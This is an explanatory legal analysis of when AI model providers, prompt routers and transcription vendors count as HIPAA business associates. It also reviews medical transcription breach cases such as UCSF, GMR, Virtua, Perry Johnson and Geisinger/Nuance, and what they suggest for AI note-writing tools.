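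The maker of a free chatbot might make the same argument, since its service is also open to everyone, but the two services differ. Relay assistants must pass on what each person says without altering it, whereas a chatbot is useful because it alters the text. The patient also takes part in a relay call, and HHS relied on a Privacy Rule provision under which the patient can object, for instance by hanging up after the assistant explains the service. A patient whose chart goes into a chatbot usually has no such opportunity. So even if the chatbot company won the argument, the physician would still need some other legal ground for giving it the record. Whether a consumer chatbot acts on a clinician's behalf without a signed agreement is a separate question.

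HHS has since revisited relay services. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) listed support for their use by patients and covered entities' staff among the aims of a forthcoming Privacy Rule, which HHS issued in November. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication and that covered entities then have another 180 days to comply. The 2004 reasoning applies less clearly to calls by a hospital's own deaf employees, because the service is then helping them do the hospital's work.

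### Routers that forward prompts

Some companies forward each customer's prompt to one of several model providers, perhaps switching to a second provider when the first is down, and run no model themselves. These routers look more like carriers than any other companies in the AI supply chain.

If the router reads only a request's address and cannot read its contents, it acts like an internet provider, and the conduit exception should cover it. Many useful features would take it outside the exception. A router that chooses a model based on a question's difficulty has to read the question, and one that keeps prompts so that customers can trace errors fails the persistence test. HHS already treats a similar service, the e-prescribing gateway, as a business associate if it needs routine access to the messages it forwards.

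The hard case in between is a company whose router forwards each prompt to the model the customer names in the request. The router needs only the model's name, but the encrypted connection ends at the router, so the whole prompt is briefly readable in its memory before the router encrypts it again and sends it on. The company can fairly say that it does not need the patient's information and keeps none of it. But the system's design exposes that information on every request, and HHS's idea of a conduit assumes that exposure is rare. The answer probably depends on whether the router could do its job if the prompt were encrypted so that only the model provider could read it. If it could, the company has a decent argument that it is a conduit, and it would have a much better one if it actually encrypted prompts that way.

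Some network firms decrypt traffic for model providers, as Cloudflare does for some of OpenAI's requests. Such a firm is harder to call a conduit because decryption is part of what the model provider hired it to do.

Another kind of intermediary removes patients' identifying details from a prompt before forwarding it to the model provider. The intermediary receives the full text, and HHS treats de-identifying data for a covered entity as a function that makes an outside company a business associate. The model provider is in a different position, because HHS says that a cloud company that receives and maintains only properly de-identified information is not a business associate. But a single missed admission date could mean that the information was not properly de-identified.

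### Processing inside sealed hardware

Some processors can set aside a protected area of memory called an enclave. The customer's software first checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running inside. It then sends the patient's text encrypted, and the text is decrypted only inside the enclave. The model runs there, and the reply leaves encrypted. If the design holds, even an operator with full control of the server can't read the patient's text.

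Enclave processing combined with zero data retention is the most promising technical basis for a conduit claim. It also bears on the gap that Crowell & Moring identified, because the company can say that it never has access to the data. HHS wrote its no-view guidance mainly about hosts that store encrypted data over time, whereas an enclave may hold data for two seconds.

The claim still conflicts with the need test, though the details depend on who controls the program inside the enclave. If the AI company wrote or chose the program, the company's software reads the summary and composes the reply, as the translation app's software does. Locking out the company's staff does not change what the company has agreed to do with the data. If a hospital instead rents the protected machine and loads its own model, the company supplying the hardware is closer to a no-view host. It processes encrypted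 data for the hospital without holding the key, which makes it a business associate under HHS's cloud guidance.

A hospital may still have good reason to prefer an enclave. It reduces the number of people who could leak the text, simplifies the company's security work, and improves the company's chance of avoiding a reportable breach if an intruder gets in. But it probably can't remove the need for a BAA.

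### Models the hospital runs itself

A company that never receives the data does not need the conduit exception. HHS said in December 2002 that merely selling or providing software to a covered entity does not make a vendor a business associate if the vendor has no access to the entity's PHI. A hospital that buys a model and runs it on its own servers has bought software in this sense, so the seller needs no BAA.

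A software seller becomes a business associate if it needs access to patient information to provide its service. HHS gives the examples of a company that hosts the software on its own server and one that sees patient information while fixing a fault. With AI models, the second is easier to overlook. A hospital whose model keeps producing garbled medication lists may send the seller a few of them or let an engineer log in remotely to watch the fault occur. Automatic error reports can also give the seller patient information if they include the prompt. To keep the seller outside HIPAA, a hospital therefore has to turn off these reports or remove patient information from them, and use invented patient data when testing faults.

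If the seller's engineer works mainly on site, the hospital can treat the engineer as part of its workforce, as HHS allows for contractors, but it then has to train and supervise another company's employee.

A hospital might download a model but run it on servers rented from a cloud company because it doesn't own enough specialised chips. The company that made the model still receives no data and stays outside HIPAA. But the cloud company is a business associate, whether or not it holds the encryption key, and the hospital needs a BAA with it before entering any patient records.

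## Is an AI provider a business associate if nobody signed a contract?

Clinicians sometimes enter patient records into AI tools without a business associate agreement (BAA). Schoolcraft, Meltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability*, cite figures showing that 66 per cent of US physicians use AI tools, while only about 23 per cent of health systems have BAAs for the outside AI products they deploy. They infer that unprotected use happens daily. The figures support this only loosely, because one counts doctors and the other counts health systems, and a doctor can use AI without entering patient data. But some records do reach AI companies that have not signed a BAA, and those companies may still owe duties under HIPAA.

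### Status by function

HHS wrote in the 2013 Omnibus Rule that a person, which includes a company, becomes a business associate "by definition, not by the act of contracting". A company can be held liable for misusing PHI as soon as it creates, receives, maintains or transmits the information on a covered entity's behalf. To make this clearer, HHS moved the exceptions, such as the one for a provider treating the patient, from the rules on contracts into the definition of a business associate.

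HHS applied the same rule to cloud companies. A customer that gives a cloud company PHI without a BAA violates the Privacy Rule and the Security Rule, which both require one.

Signing a BAA does not create business associate status either. A software seller that never receives patient data stays outside HIPAA even if a hospital insisted on a BAA, although it would still owe the hospital whatever it promised in the agreement. BCLP's *The HIPAA Trap Part 2* notes that a BAA can add contractual liability to the liability a business associate already has under the HIPAA rules.

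The Privacy Rule lets a business associate use or disclose PHI only as its agreement permits or as the law requires, so a business associate without a BAA has almost no permitted uses. On a literal reading, the company violates HIPAA merely by answering the physician's prompt. HHS puts this more mildly in its cloud guidance, telling companies that hold PHI not to use it in ways inconsistent with the rules.

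Clinicians tend to treat the BAA as a yes-or-no test. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed clinicians' discussions of AI note-writing tools and found them warning one another not to use a tool without one. That is sound advice for choosing a tool, but it doesn't determine what duties the company has when someone uses its tool without a BAA.

### Is the company working for the hospital?

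The definition covers only companies that handle PHI "on behalf of" a covered entity. If a physician in solo practice pastes a discharge summary into a consumer AI account, the physician is the covered entity and has chosen the service to do some of the practice's work. The company can object that its terms forbid PHI, but it can't easily deny that a covered entity asked for its help.

An employed resident is a harder case. Suppose the hospital bans unapproved chatbots, the company's terms ban PHI, and the resident pastes the summary into a personal account anyway. The hospital didn't choose the company, and the company didn't agree to work for the hospital.

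The argument for business associate status starts with the fact that rewriting discharge instructions is the hospital's job, and the result goes to the hospital's patient. The hospital is also answerable for the resident, because the eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* makes a covered entity liable under HIPAA for violations by its agents, including workforce members, acting within the scope of their agency.

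HHS reads that scope broadly, to include work that an agent does carelessly or in disregard of a specific instruction. HHS gives the example of a business associate that sends a health plan more information than necessary, contrary to the covered entity's clear instructions. Conduct generally falls outside the scope only if it is solely for the benefit of the agent or a third party, or isn't meant to serve any purpose of the covered entity. A resident who breaks the ban to finish the hospital's paperwork sooner is still serving the hospital's purpose, so the ban probably doesn't protect the hospital. If the disclosure counts as the hospital's, the company has received PHI from a covered entity to do that entity's work.

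However, an employer can be liable for an employee's conduct without being bound by the employee's choice of supplier. A hospital may have to pay for a collision its ambulance driver causes, but the driver can't ordinarily buy a new ambulance in its name. The agency provision determines who pays a penalty, and the definition of a business associate contains nothing like it. HHS has also tended to explain "on behalf of" in terms of hiring, as when a covered entity hires a vendor to run personal health records for its patients. The regulation similarly defines a subcontractor as someone to whom a business associate "delegates" a function, and a hospital that has banned a tool has not delegated anything to the company that makes it.

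The company's own ban on PHI strengthens this argument, but probably not decisively. In its cloud guidance, HHS accepts that a company may not know that a customer is storing PHI on its service, and offers the company a defence to penalties. The company would not need that defence if ignorance kept it from being a business associate. A ban that the company never enforces is unlikely to protect it from that status any more than ignorance does. The wording of the ban also matters, because a company that only warns users may still expect some of them to enter PHI. Bricker Graydon's *ChatGPT in Healthcare* reports that OpenAI used to warn users against uploading confidential information. OpenAI now bars customers without a BAA from using its services with PHI.

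The cloud guidance doesn't settle the resident's case because HHS was considering a covered entity or business associate that uses a cloud service itself. Here the customer is an employee with a personal account.

Lawyers and scholars have mostly addressed clinicians' obligations. In August 2023, Workplace Privacy Report's *ChatGPT and HIPAA* advised healthcare providers to determine whether a company is a business associate before sharing PHI with it. Genevieve Kanter, a public policy professor, warned in the USC Price School's *Why doctors using ChatGPT are unknowingly violating HIPAA* that clinicians who use chatbots for notes or insurance letters may be breaking privacy law. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment Compliance Through Contracting, BAAs and Data Governance* (2026) tells organisations to keep all PHI out of public AI tools.

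Rezaeikhonakdar (2023) writes in *AI Chatbots and Challenges of HIPAA Compliance for AI Developers and Vendors* that AI developers become business associates when they process PHI on a covered entity's behalf, but that HIPAA no longer protects PHI a physician gives to a developer outside the definition. Rezaeikhonakdar thinks this gap is important because many developers are technology companies outside HIPAA's traditional scope. But being a technology company is a weak reason to exclude a developer, since the definition has no industry test and HHS applies it to cloud hosts and shredding firms. The gap exists only when the company isn't acting for the covered entity.

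An AI company is probably a business associate when a solo physician enters patient data through their own account. The company has the better argument that it is not one when it and the hospital both prohibited the use and neither knew of it. That argument weakens if either finds out and lets the use continue. A hospital that knows its residents draft notes in a chatbot every week and does not object has arguably accepted the company's help, which agency law calls ratification.

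A resident might also sign a BAA for an individual clinician account without authority to bind the hospital. Schoolcraft and colleagues say that whether clinicians can sign their own BAAs is a legally complex question, and that most hospitals would require approval anyway. If the signature is invalid, the hospital lacks the assurance HIPAA requires. But the company could hardly deny that it is a business associate, because it offered the account for this kind of work.

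A company can be a business associate for some of its services and not for others. For example, HHS treats a vendor that offers personal health records both directly to patients and on behalf of hospitals as a business associate only for the hospitals' records. An AI company with a BAA for a hospital's workspace therefore cannot assume that the BAA also covers the personal account of a resident at that hospital.

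The hospital is in much the same position whether or not the company is a business associate. If it is, the hospital has disclosed PHI without a BAA. If it isn't, a member of the hospital's staff has given a patient's record to an outside party. If the hospital argues that the disclosure served its own treatment of the patient, which needs no permission from the patient, it effectively admits that the company was helping with the hospital's work. Either way, HIPAA's presumption of a breach applies. Schoolcraft and colleagues add that deleting the chat afterwards doesn't make the disclosure lawful. They consider direct civil penalties against individual clinicians unlikely, but employers have to discipline staff for unauthorised disclosures, with measures from retraining to dismissal.

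### The 30-day defence

A company that didn't know it held PHI may still be liable. For violations before February 18, 2009, a covered entity had a complete defence if it didn't know of the violation and could not reasonably have known. Congress removed that defence in the HITECH Act, so HHS can now penalise even an unknowing violation, at the lowest penalty tier. Prompt correction is still a defence under section 160.410 of the eCFR.

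To use it, the covered entity or business associate must satisfy HHS that the violation was not due to wilful neglect and that the company corrected it within 30 days of the date the company first knew of the violation, or would have known with reasonable diligence. HHS can allow more time. Reasonable diligence means the care expected of someone "seeking to satisfy a legal requirement under similar circumstances", so a company can't delay the start of the 30 days by avoiding information that a careful company would have noticed.

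In 2013 HHS explained that the company must know of the violation, not just the underlying facts. HHS called this a higher standard than other laws often set. A company might learn of a violation from an employee, a complaint, HHS itself or unusual activity in its audit logs. Some commenters wanted the 30 days to start only when HHS notified the company of a complaint. HHS refused, reasoning that companies would then have little incentive to find and fix problems themselves.

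The cloud guidance seems to start the period earlier. HHS's example is the point when a cloud company knew or should have known that a customer was keeping PHI in its cloud. For a company that knows which customers have BAAs, the two standards are nearly the same, because keeping PHI for a customer without one is itself a violation.

An AI company has more difficulty recognising PHI. A discharge summary in a chat may come from the patient, a relative, or a therapist who never bills electronically and so falls outside HIPAA. The text alone doesn't show that a covered entity sent it. A hospital email address on the account, or a prompt that begins "my patient", would make that much harder to deny. OpenAI knows the profession of anyone with a ChatGPT for Clinicians account. If such a user pasted in charts without signing the BAA, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known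 it was receiving PHI.

Suppose a resident sends the company's support desk a screenshot of a chart on March 1, and the legal department first hears of it on April 20. HHS could count from March 1, because the law generally treats what an agent learns at work as the employer's knowledge. HHS recognises an exception for agents who act outside the scope of their job, and the company could argue that the support worker did so by not passing the message on. But HHS could ask whether a careful company would have trained its support staff to report patient records.

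Wilful neglect is a "conscious, intentional failure or reckless indifference" to the duty to comply, according to the eCFR. It rules out the defence, even when the neglect is the reason a company was unaware of the violation. A company that disabled its patient-record alerts because they were inconvenient would risk losing the defence. Correcting the problem within 30 days would then reduce the minimum penalty but not prevent a penalty.

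### Does scanning prompts count as knowing?

AI companies already use software to scan prompts for misuse. HHS could argue that such a company should also have noticed the discharge summaries. Reasonable diligence depends on the circumstances, and a company that scans every prompt could look for hospital record numbers at little extra cost. HHS's mention of audit logs also suggests that a company may be responsible for signs of trouble in its own systems even before an employee reads them.

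However, a classifier built to recognise requests for help with a cyberattack does not identify patient data. The model does process every word of every prompt, but if processing text counted as knowing its contents, an AI company would know of every violation immediately, and the regulation's reference to what a company would have known with reasonable diligence would be pointless. HHS accepts that a cloud company can be unaware of data its machines hold. HIPAA does not expressly require a general-purpose service to search its customers' text for PHI, and such searches would intrude on users' privacy.

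Scanning for other purposes therefore probably doesn't give a company constructive knowledge, the legal term for what it should have known. The case changes if the software produces a relevant result, such as a "medical record" label stored alongside a chat from a verified clinician. This discourages companies from building filters for PHI, because a company with one becomes responsible for every alert it ignores, while a company without one can plead ignorance. The wilful neglect rule limits how far a company can rely on ignorance, especially if it promotes its consumer product to clinicians. Surveys showing that clinicians use unapproved tools give companies a reason to take precautions, but they wouldn't start the 30 days because they don't identify a particular violation.

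Human review makes it easier to prove what a provider knew. If one of Google's reviewers sees a hospital's discharge summary under the words "rewrite this for my patient", the reviewer knows most of the relevant facts. But contractors see chats without the user's account, so they may recognise a violation without knowing which hospital it concerns.

### Comply, return or destroy

HHS gives a cloud company three options once it learns that it holds PHI: come into compliance with HIPAA, securely return the data to the customer, or securely destroy the data if the customer agrees. After returning or destroying the data, the company is no longer a business associate. HHS recommends that it keep a record of what it did.

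These options fit a storage company better than a consumer chatbot. Compliance would require a BAA, which companies generally don't offer with consumer accounts. Returning the summary to the resident's phone would put another copy of the patient's record on a personal device. Destroying it makes the most sense because the hospital still has the original. But the company may have dealt only with the resident, who might not have authority to agree to this for the hospital.

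The duty to report a breach to the covered entity raises the same problem. Under the eCFR's *§ 164.410 Notification by a business associate*, a business associate is treated as discovering a breach on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. A company that can't identify the hospital would have to ask the account holder, who may not want the hospital to find out.

The 30 days may also be too short for a company's ordinary deletion process. Anthropic can take up to 30 days to remove a deleted chat from its storage systems, so a company with a similar process could miss the deadline if it waited a week to start. A court order like the one in the New York Times case could prevent deletion, and HHS could then extend the period. In its cloud guidance, HHS accepts that destroying data is infeasible when another law requires a company to keep it, although it was discussing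 what happens when a BAA ends.

### When the missing contract is further down the chain

A clinic may have a BAA with its application vendor while another agreement in the chain is missing. For example, a clinic might buy a note-writing tool from a vendor that sends transcripts to a model provider, which rents servers from a cloud host. All three companies are business associates if they handle PHI to produce the clinic's notes. HHS holds business associates, including subcontractors, directly liable whether or not they have signed an agreement.

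Each agreement must be at least as strict as the one above it. For example, if the clinic doesn't let the vendor de-identify PHI, the vendor can't let the model provider do so. A missing agreement at the top therefore affects every company below. If the clinic never signed a BAA with the vendor, the vendor has no permission to pass on to the model provider, even if those two companies have signed an otherwise sound BAA.

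| Missing agreement | Company without the agreement | What the clinic or hospital has violated |
|---|---|---|
| Solo physician and model provider | Probably a business associate | The Privacy and Security Rules' requirement of a BAA |
| Hospital and model provider, where staff use consumer accounts against policy | Disputed | The Privacy Rule, through an impermissible disclosure by its staff |
| Clinic and application vendor | Business associate | The Privacy and Security Rules' requirement of a BAA |
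| Application vendor and model provider | Business associate | Nothing by that fact alone; the vendor is in violation |
| Model provider and cloud host | Business associate | Nothing by that fact alone; the model provider is in violation |

In the last two cases the clinic has done what HIPAA requires by getting assurances from its own vendor. It still has to notify patients if the vendor's disclosure was a breach. If the clinic knows that the vendor's pattern of conduct materially breaches their agreement, it must also take reasonable steps to stop that conduct and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible. A clinic that doesn't do this violates the Privacy Rule itself.

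The clinic can also be liable for the vendor's violation if the vendor is its agent. HHS says this depends mainly on whether the clinic can give the vendor instructions as the work proceeds. If the clinic can only amend the contract or sue, the vendor generally isn't its agent. HHS thinks a company de-identifying data for a small provider would probably not be an agent, because the provider would lack the expertise to direct the work. Most clinics likewise lack that expertise when a vendor chooses and runs an AI model. A large hospital that tells its vendor which model to use and how to handle each type of record is more likely to be liable. The vendor's knowledge may then count as the hospital's, which could start the hospital's own 30-day period.

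The model provider may have the best claim to the 30-day defence, because it may see only a software company's API account and have no sign that the transcripts come from a clinic. That claim weakens if the software company's account name, website or support requests show that it sells medical note-taking software.

HHS does not treat a company that receives PHI from a vendor as a business associate if the vendor discloses the PHI for its own management or legal needs, such as consulting its lawyers about a dispute. Unless the law requires the disclosure, the vendor must obtain reasonable assurances that the recipient will keep the information confidential and report any breach. A vendor might describe its use of an AI company this way, for example when the AI company summarises customer complaints that mention patients. This would be hard to defend if the AI company were drafting the clinic's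 notes, because the clinic hired the vendor to do that work.

A clinic may have no easy way to discover that an agreement is missing further down the chain of subcontractors. One commenter asked HHS to make business associates name their subcontractors within 30 days of a covered entity's request. HHS declined, calling it an undue burden, but left covered entities free to demand the list by contract. A clinic that wants to know which companies receive its transcripts, and whether they have signed BAAs, should make that disclosure a term of its agreement with the vendor.

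## What do medical transcription cases show about outsourcing clinical notes?

Doctors were sending patient information to outside companies for note-writing long before language models existed. In medical transcription, a doctor dictates after a visit, a typist elsewhere turns the recording into a note or letter, and the document goes back into the chart. HHS guidance dating from 2002 lists independent medical transcriptionists as business associates, along with accountants and lawyers whose work involves seeing patient records. A typist could hardly qualify as a conduit, because the job requires listening to the whole recording. An AI tool that records a visit and drafts the note does much the same work, so transcription is its closest precedent. Five incidents between 2003 and 2023 show what can go wrong.

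### An unpaid typist in Pakistan

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) medical center had used Transcription Stat, a firm in Sausalito, California, for 20 years. According to California Healthline's *San Francisco Chronicle Examines Privacy Issues Related to Outsourced Medical Records*, Transcription Stat gave some of the work to a transcriber in Florida, who sent it to another in Texas, who hired a woman in Pakistan. On October 7, 2003, she e-mailed UCSF and threatened to post patients' voice files and records from two of its campuses online unless she received more money. The Health Care Blog's *Medical privacy* reports that the unpaid bill was $500.

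She had attached patient files to the e-mail, so UCSF had to take the threat seriously. According to California Healthline's *Indian Workers Threaten To Expose Confidential U.S. Medical Files*, she withdrew the threat after another transcriptionist in the chain paid her. A few months later, workers in India made a similar threat involving other American patients' files.

HIPAA gave the government few ways to respond. Most covered entities had to comply with the Privacy Rule from April 2003, but HHS gave them up to another year to add the new terms to existing written contracts, as long as nobody renewed or changed those contracts. A hospital that had used the same supplier for 20 years might not yet have needed a BAA with it. HHS also had no direct power over Transcription Stat or the subcontractors below it. Today all of them would be business associates, although a penalty would be hard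 to collect in Pakistan.

California politicians focused on records being sent abroad. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on employee benefits, reported on a bill from a state legislator named Figueroa to stop anyone holding Californians' patient information from sending it out of the country. The bill would have kept UCSF's files out of Pakistan, but they could still have passed through people in Florida and Texas whom the hospital had never hired.

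### Transcripts in search results

GMR Transcription Services, a California company, let customers upload recordings and collect the transcripts online. It used at least 100 typists in North America for non-medical work. But from at least January 2009 to May 2012, its system automatically sent every medical recording to Fedtrans, a company in India, which passed it to its own independent typists.

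According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, a major search engine indexed thousands of medical transcripts that Fedtrans had prepared between March and October 2011. Fedtrans kept the files as readable text on a system that anyone could open without a password. Some transcripts included notes on psychiatric disorders, drug abuse, pregnancy loss and examinations of children.

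GMR's contract with Fedtrans did not require secure storage, encrypted transfer or individual logins for typists. GMR also did not ask to see Fedtrans's written security programme or any audit of its network. The FTC alleged that GMR was meanwhile telling customers that their material was "highly secure" and "never divulged to anyone".

GMR Transcription (2014) said in a press statement that Fedtrans had left a port open by mistake, and that GMR had promptly asked Google to remove the data. That may accurately describe the technical fault, but the FTC's complaint was that GMR had never checked Fedtrans's security. The FTC charged the company and its two main owners with deception, for promising security, and with unfairness, for not taking cheap precautions against a harm that patients could neither see nor avoid. Neither charge depended on HIPAA, so an AI company that is not a business associate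 could still face both.

The FTC announced the settlement in January 2014 and later approved it as a final order lasting 20 years. Under the order, which doesn't bind Fedtrans, GMR must choose service providers that can protect the data, require safeguards in its contracts with them, and have an outside assessor check its security every two years.

Three practices in Virtua Medical Group, a network of doctors in southern New Jersey, sent dictation directly to Best Medical Transcription, a company in Georgia. In January 2016, Best Medical updated the software on the site where it kept finished transcripts and accidentally removed the password protection. A Google search for a patient's name could then bring up the file. The exposure affected up to 1,654 patients.

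Best Medical restored the password on January 15 without telling Virtua, but Google still held copies. On January 22 a patient told Virtua by phone that her daughter had found parts of her records through a search. *Virtua Medical Group Agrees to Pay Nearly $418,000, Tighten Data Security* (Dissent, 2018) reproduces the state's account of what followed. Virtua finished its investigation on February 4, called in the police and the FBI, and asked Google to clear the whole site from its cache. It also spent many hours removing 462 patients' records from Google one at a time. Patients received notice in March.

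### Thirteen million people at one vendor

Perry Johnson & Associates, a Nevada transcription company, worked for large hospital systems such as Northwell Health in New York and Cook County Health in Chicago. In March 2023 hackers got into its systems with an employee's login. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports the New York attorney general's findings that the company did not use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, and stored patients' files unencrypted. The company's software recorded the intruders' movements but did not alert the security team. The company learned of the theft about two months later, when the hackers contacted it.

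HealthITSecurity's *Medical Transcription Service Data Breach Impacts Multiple Health Systems* (2023) gave the federal count of victims in November 2023 as nearly 9 million. By November 2026 the count was 13.3 million, including 4.2 million New Yorkers, according to Ledda's *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* (2026). The stolen files held diagnoses, test results, medication names and Social Security numbers.

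Hospitals learned late of a breach at the transcription vendor Perry Johnson, and patients learned even later. On July 21, Perry Johnson told Cook County Health about a security incident, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Cook County Health Says Information of 1.2 Million Patients Has Potentially Been*. It confirmed on July 26 that the data of the system's patients might be involved, according to Dissent (2023), in *PJ&A data breach also affected millions of Northwell Health patients*. A patient's lawsuit alleged that the intruders had access from March 27 to May 2 and that Northwell and its vendor hid the breach from the public until November 3, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Class Action Alleges Northwell Covered Up Breach Exposing Records of 3.9M Patients* (2023).

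HIPAA gives a vendor at most 60 days after discovering a breach to notify its client. Perry Johnson's software had recorded the intrusion as it happened, so a diligent company would have noticed it early. HHS could therefore argue that the 60 days began before the hackers made contact, which would make the July notice late.

### A login that outlived the job

Of these vendors, Nuance Communications is the most like an AI supplier. It sells speech recognition and conversational AI, and Microsoft bought it in 2022, according to TechTarget's *Geisinger Health, Nuance reach $5M settlement over data breach*. Nuance licensed software to Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, and had access to patient information to provide related services.

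In November 2023 Nuance dismissed an engineer and left his login working. Two days later he used it to copy the records of more than a million Geisinger patients. The files held names, birth dates, record numbers and admission or discharge codes, but no Social Security or insurance details. Geisinger discovered the access on November 29 and told Nuance, which then cut it off (Geisinger, 2024). Patients learned of it in June 2024, nearly seven months later, because investigators had asked Nuance to hold back the notices, which HIPAA permits.

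The engineer pleaded guilty in February 2026, after two years in jail. The HIPAA Journal's *Former Nuance Employee Sentenced for 1.2 Million-record Geisinger Health System Data Breach* (2026) reports a sentence of time served and three years' supervised release, with no fine. Geisinger had claimed about $550,000 in costs, but the judge ordered no restitution.

### Who paid

The threat to UCSF ended with a private payment inside the chain. The other four cases led to settlements or lawsuits.

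| Case | People affected | Hospital or clinic | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMR | Thousands | Not a party | No payment announced; 20-year order |
| Virtua | Up to 1,654 | $417,816 to New Jersey | $30,508 to New Jersey, with another $169,492 suspended |
| Perry Johnson | 13.3 million | Lawsuits from patients | $300,000 to four states, and $9.7 million more if it fails to make security reforms |
| Geisinger | More than 1.2 million | $5 million to patients, jointly with Nuance | The same joint $5 million |

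Virtua paid nearly 14 times what its vendor, Best Medical, had to pay for exposing patient files. New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs' *Defunct Georgia Vendor Responsible for Exposing Virtua Medical Group Patient Files Online* (2018) explains that the state suspended most of Best Medical's settlement because of the company's finances. The company had dissolved the year before, and its owner accepted a permanent ban on owning or managing a business in New Jersey.

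The state fined Virtua for more than choosing a bad vendor. It alleged that Virtua had never properly analysed the risk of sending records to Best Medical, had not trained its staff in security, and was slow to respond. In a comment on Dissent's 2018 post, Jeff Drummond pointed out that HIPAA doesn't require covered entities to audit their vendors. But a clinic that hasn't asked how its vendor stores transcripts will struggle to show that it analysed the risk.

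The amounts bear little relation to the number of patients affected. Virtua paid about $253 per patient. Perry Johnson paid about two cents, or 75 cents if the states ever collect the suspended $9.7 million. Different officials negotiated these settlements years apart, and the figures exclude anything patients win in their own lawsuits. Still, a hospital may not be able to recover its losses from a vendor after a large breach.

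Patients also sued the hospitals, even though the Perry Johnson hackers had not entered the hospitals' own networks. Mayo and Schwartz's *Class Action Complaint* lists Northwell ahead of Perry Johnson as a defendant. South Shore Press' *Healthcare provider accused of negligence following data breach* reports a June 2024 suit against Cook County Health. In the Geisinger litigation, the *Settlement Agreement* (2025) records that patients accused both Geisinger and Nuance of negligence but only Geisinger of breaching a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a provider may owe its patients. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Geisinger, Nuance Reach $5 Million Settlement After Data Breach* (2026) reports that the court gave final approval in March 2026 and that patients could claim credit monitoring and either up to $5,000 for documented losses or a share of the remaining cash.

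### What carries over to AI note-writing

The chain behind an AI note-writing tool, from application vendor to model provider to cloud company, resembles the one that carried UCSF's notes to Pakistan, though the businesses are bigger. A large model provider is easier to trace than a freelance typist and unlikely to hold records hostage over $500. But the software forwards recordings automatically, as GMR's did, so nobody decides where each one should go. If the vendor changes model providers, the next day's patient data may go to a company the clinic has never heard of.

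The GMR order suggests two things a clinic can require from its vendor besides a list of subcontractors: the security terms the vendor has agreed with the model provider, and the latest outside audit of each company that stores recordings.

HIPAA does not forbid sending PHI abroad. HHS's cloud guidance allows foreign storage under a BAA but warns that the risks vary greatly with the location. An AI vendor might keep its computing in the United States but employ staff overseas to correct drafts or investigate faults. A promise to keep data on American servers does not limit who can log in to them. If an overseas worker misuses a record, American officials will probably pursue the American company, as the FTC did with GMR.

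A transcription vendor may still hold copies of notes after it finishes the work. Best Medical had already typed the transcripts on its site, and Virtua's doctors needed them in the chart, not on a server in Georgia. A BAA must require the vendor to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible. But HIPAA sets no deadline for deleting the files from each completed job, and a contract can last 20 years, as UCSF's relationship with Transcription Stat did. The 2026 settlement requires Perry Johnson to manage the retention and disposal of the health data it receives.

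An AI tool can leave more copies of patient data than a typist does, because the application vendor and the model provider may both store data from the same visit. A clinic therefore needs a deletion period for each copy. Other copies may remain after the vendor deletes its own, as Virtua found with Google's cache.

Zero data retention would not have prevented the Geisinger theft, because the engineer copied patient records from Geisinger, not old prompts or recordings from Nuance. He used a login that Nuance should have cancelled. Some AI note-writing tools need similar standing access because they read the chart before a visit and file the note afterwards. A hospital should be able to cut off that access itself and should monitor its use, as Geisinger evidently did.

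A hospital can't assume that its transcription vendor will be the first to know about a problem. UCSF learned of its problem from the typist, Virtua from a patient and Perry Johnson from the hackers, while Geisinger had to alert Nuance.

A longer chain of vendors also slows breach notification. Suppose a cloud company discovers a breach and takes the full 60 days to tell the model provider, which takes 60 more to tell the application vendor, which takes 60 more to tell the clinic. The clinic then has its own 60 days to notify patients, who could wait 240 days. Each company must act without unreasonable delay, so taking the maximum every time would be hard to defend. Still, a clinic would do better to write a limit of a few days into its BAA and require the vendor to impose the same limit down the chain.

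### Where AI note tools differ

A dictated letter contains what the doctor chose to say, while an AI note-writing tool generally records the visit itself, including the patient's voice, remarks about relatives and things the doctor would have left out of the chart. A leaked recording therefore exposes more than a leaked dictation transcript. Recording patients has also led to lawsuits over consent, an issue dictation rarely raised because the doctor was usually alone.

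Typists and language models also make different kinds of errors. A typist who can't make out a drug name can leave a blank for the doctor to fill, whereas a language model tends to produce a complete, fluent sentence whether or not the recording supports it. It may add a normal heart examination that nobody performed, because notes of that type usually contain one. A doctor checking a note will probably notice a garbled word but can much more easily miss a plausible false sentence, particularly at the end of a long clinic. Once the doctor signs the note, other clinicians may rely on it.

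Privacy law is poorly suited to false statements in AI-drafted notes. The Security Rule requires protecting patient data from improper alteration, and New Jersey accused Best Medical of lacking policies to do so. But that duty mainly concerns people or faults that change or destroy existing records, and a model that writes a false sentence in a new draft has not altered one. The clinician who signs the note is mostly responsible for the mistake. The vendor is responsible only to the extent that its contract, negligence law or product liability law makes it so.

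The risk of invented text is also a reason not to delete everything right away. If the vendor erases the recording as soon as it delivers the draft, a hacker has less to steal, but a doctor who doubts a sentence a week later can't check it against the recording. New Jersey faulted Virtua for having no procedure to keep exact, retrievable copies of the records on Best Medical's site, so regulators can object to keeping too little as well as too much. A sensible compromise is to keep the recording until the clinician has signed the note, plus a short fixed period for corrections, and then delete it.

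The Perry Johnson breach affected 13.3 million people, so transcription services could already cause enormous breaches. The newer risk may be that many vendors depend on one model provider. Competing note-writing tools can run on the same company's model, so a hospital that splits its work between two vendors to spread the risk may be sending all of it to the same provider. A faulty model update could also put the same error into notes at hundreds of clinics on the same day, while a typist who habitually mishears a drug name affects only their own letters.

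A typist also learns a surgeon's accent and favourite abbreviations on the job and keeps that knowledge after leaving. When a vendor trains a model on clinicians' notes, what the model learns becomes part of a product the vendor can sell to other customers.

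## What have regulators punished when vendors held patient data?

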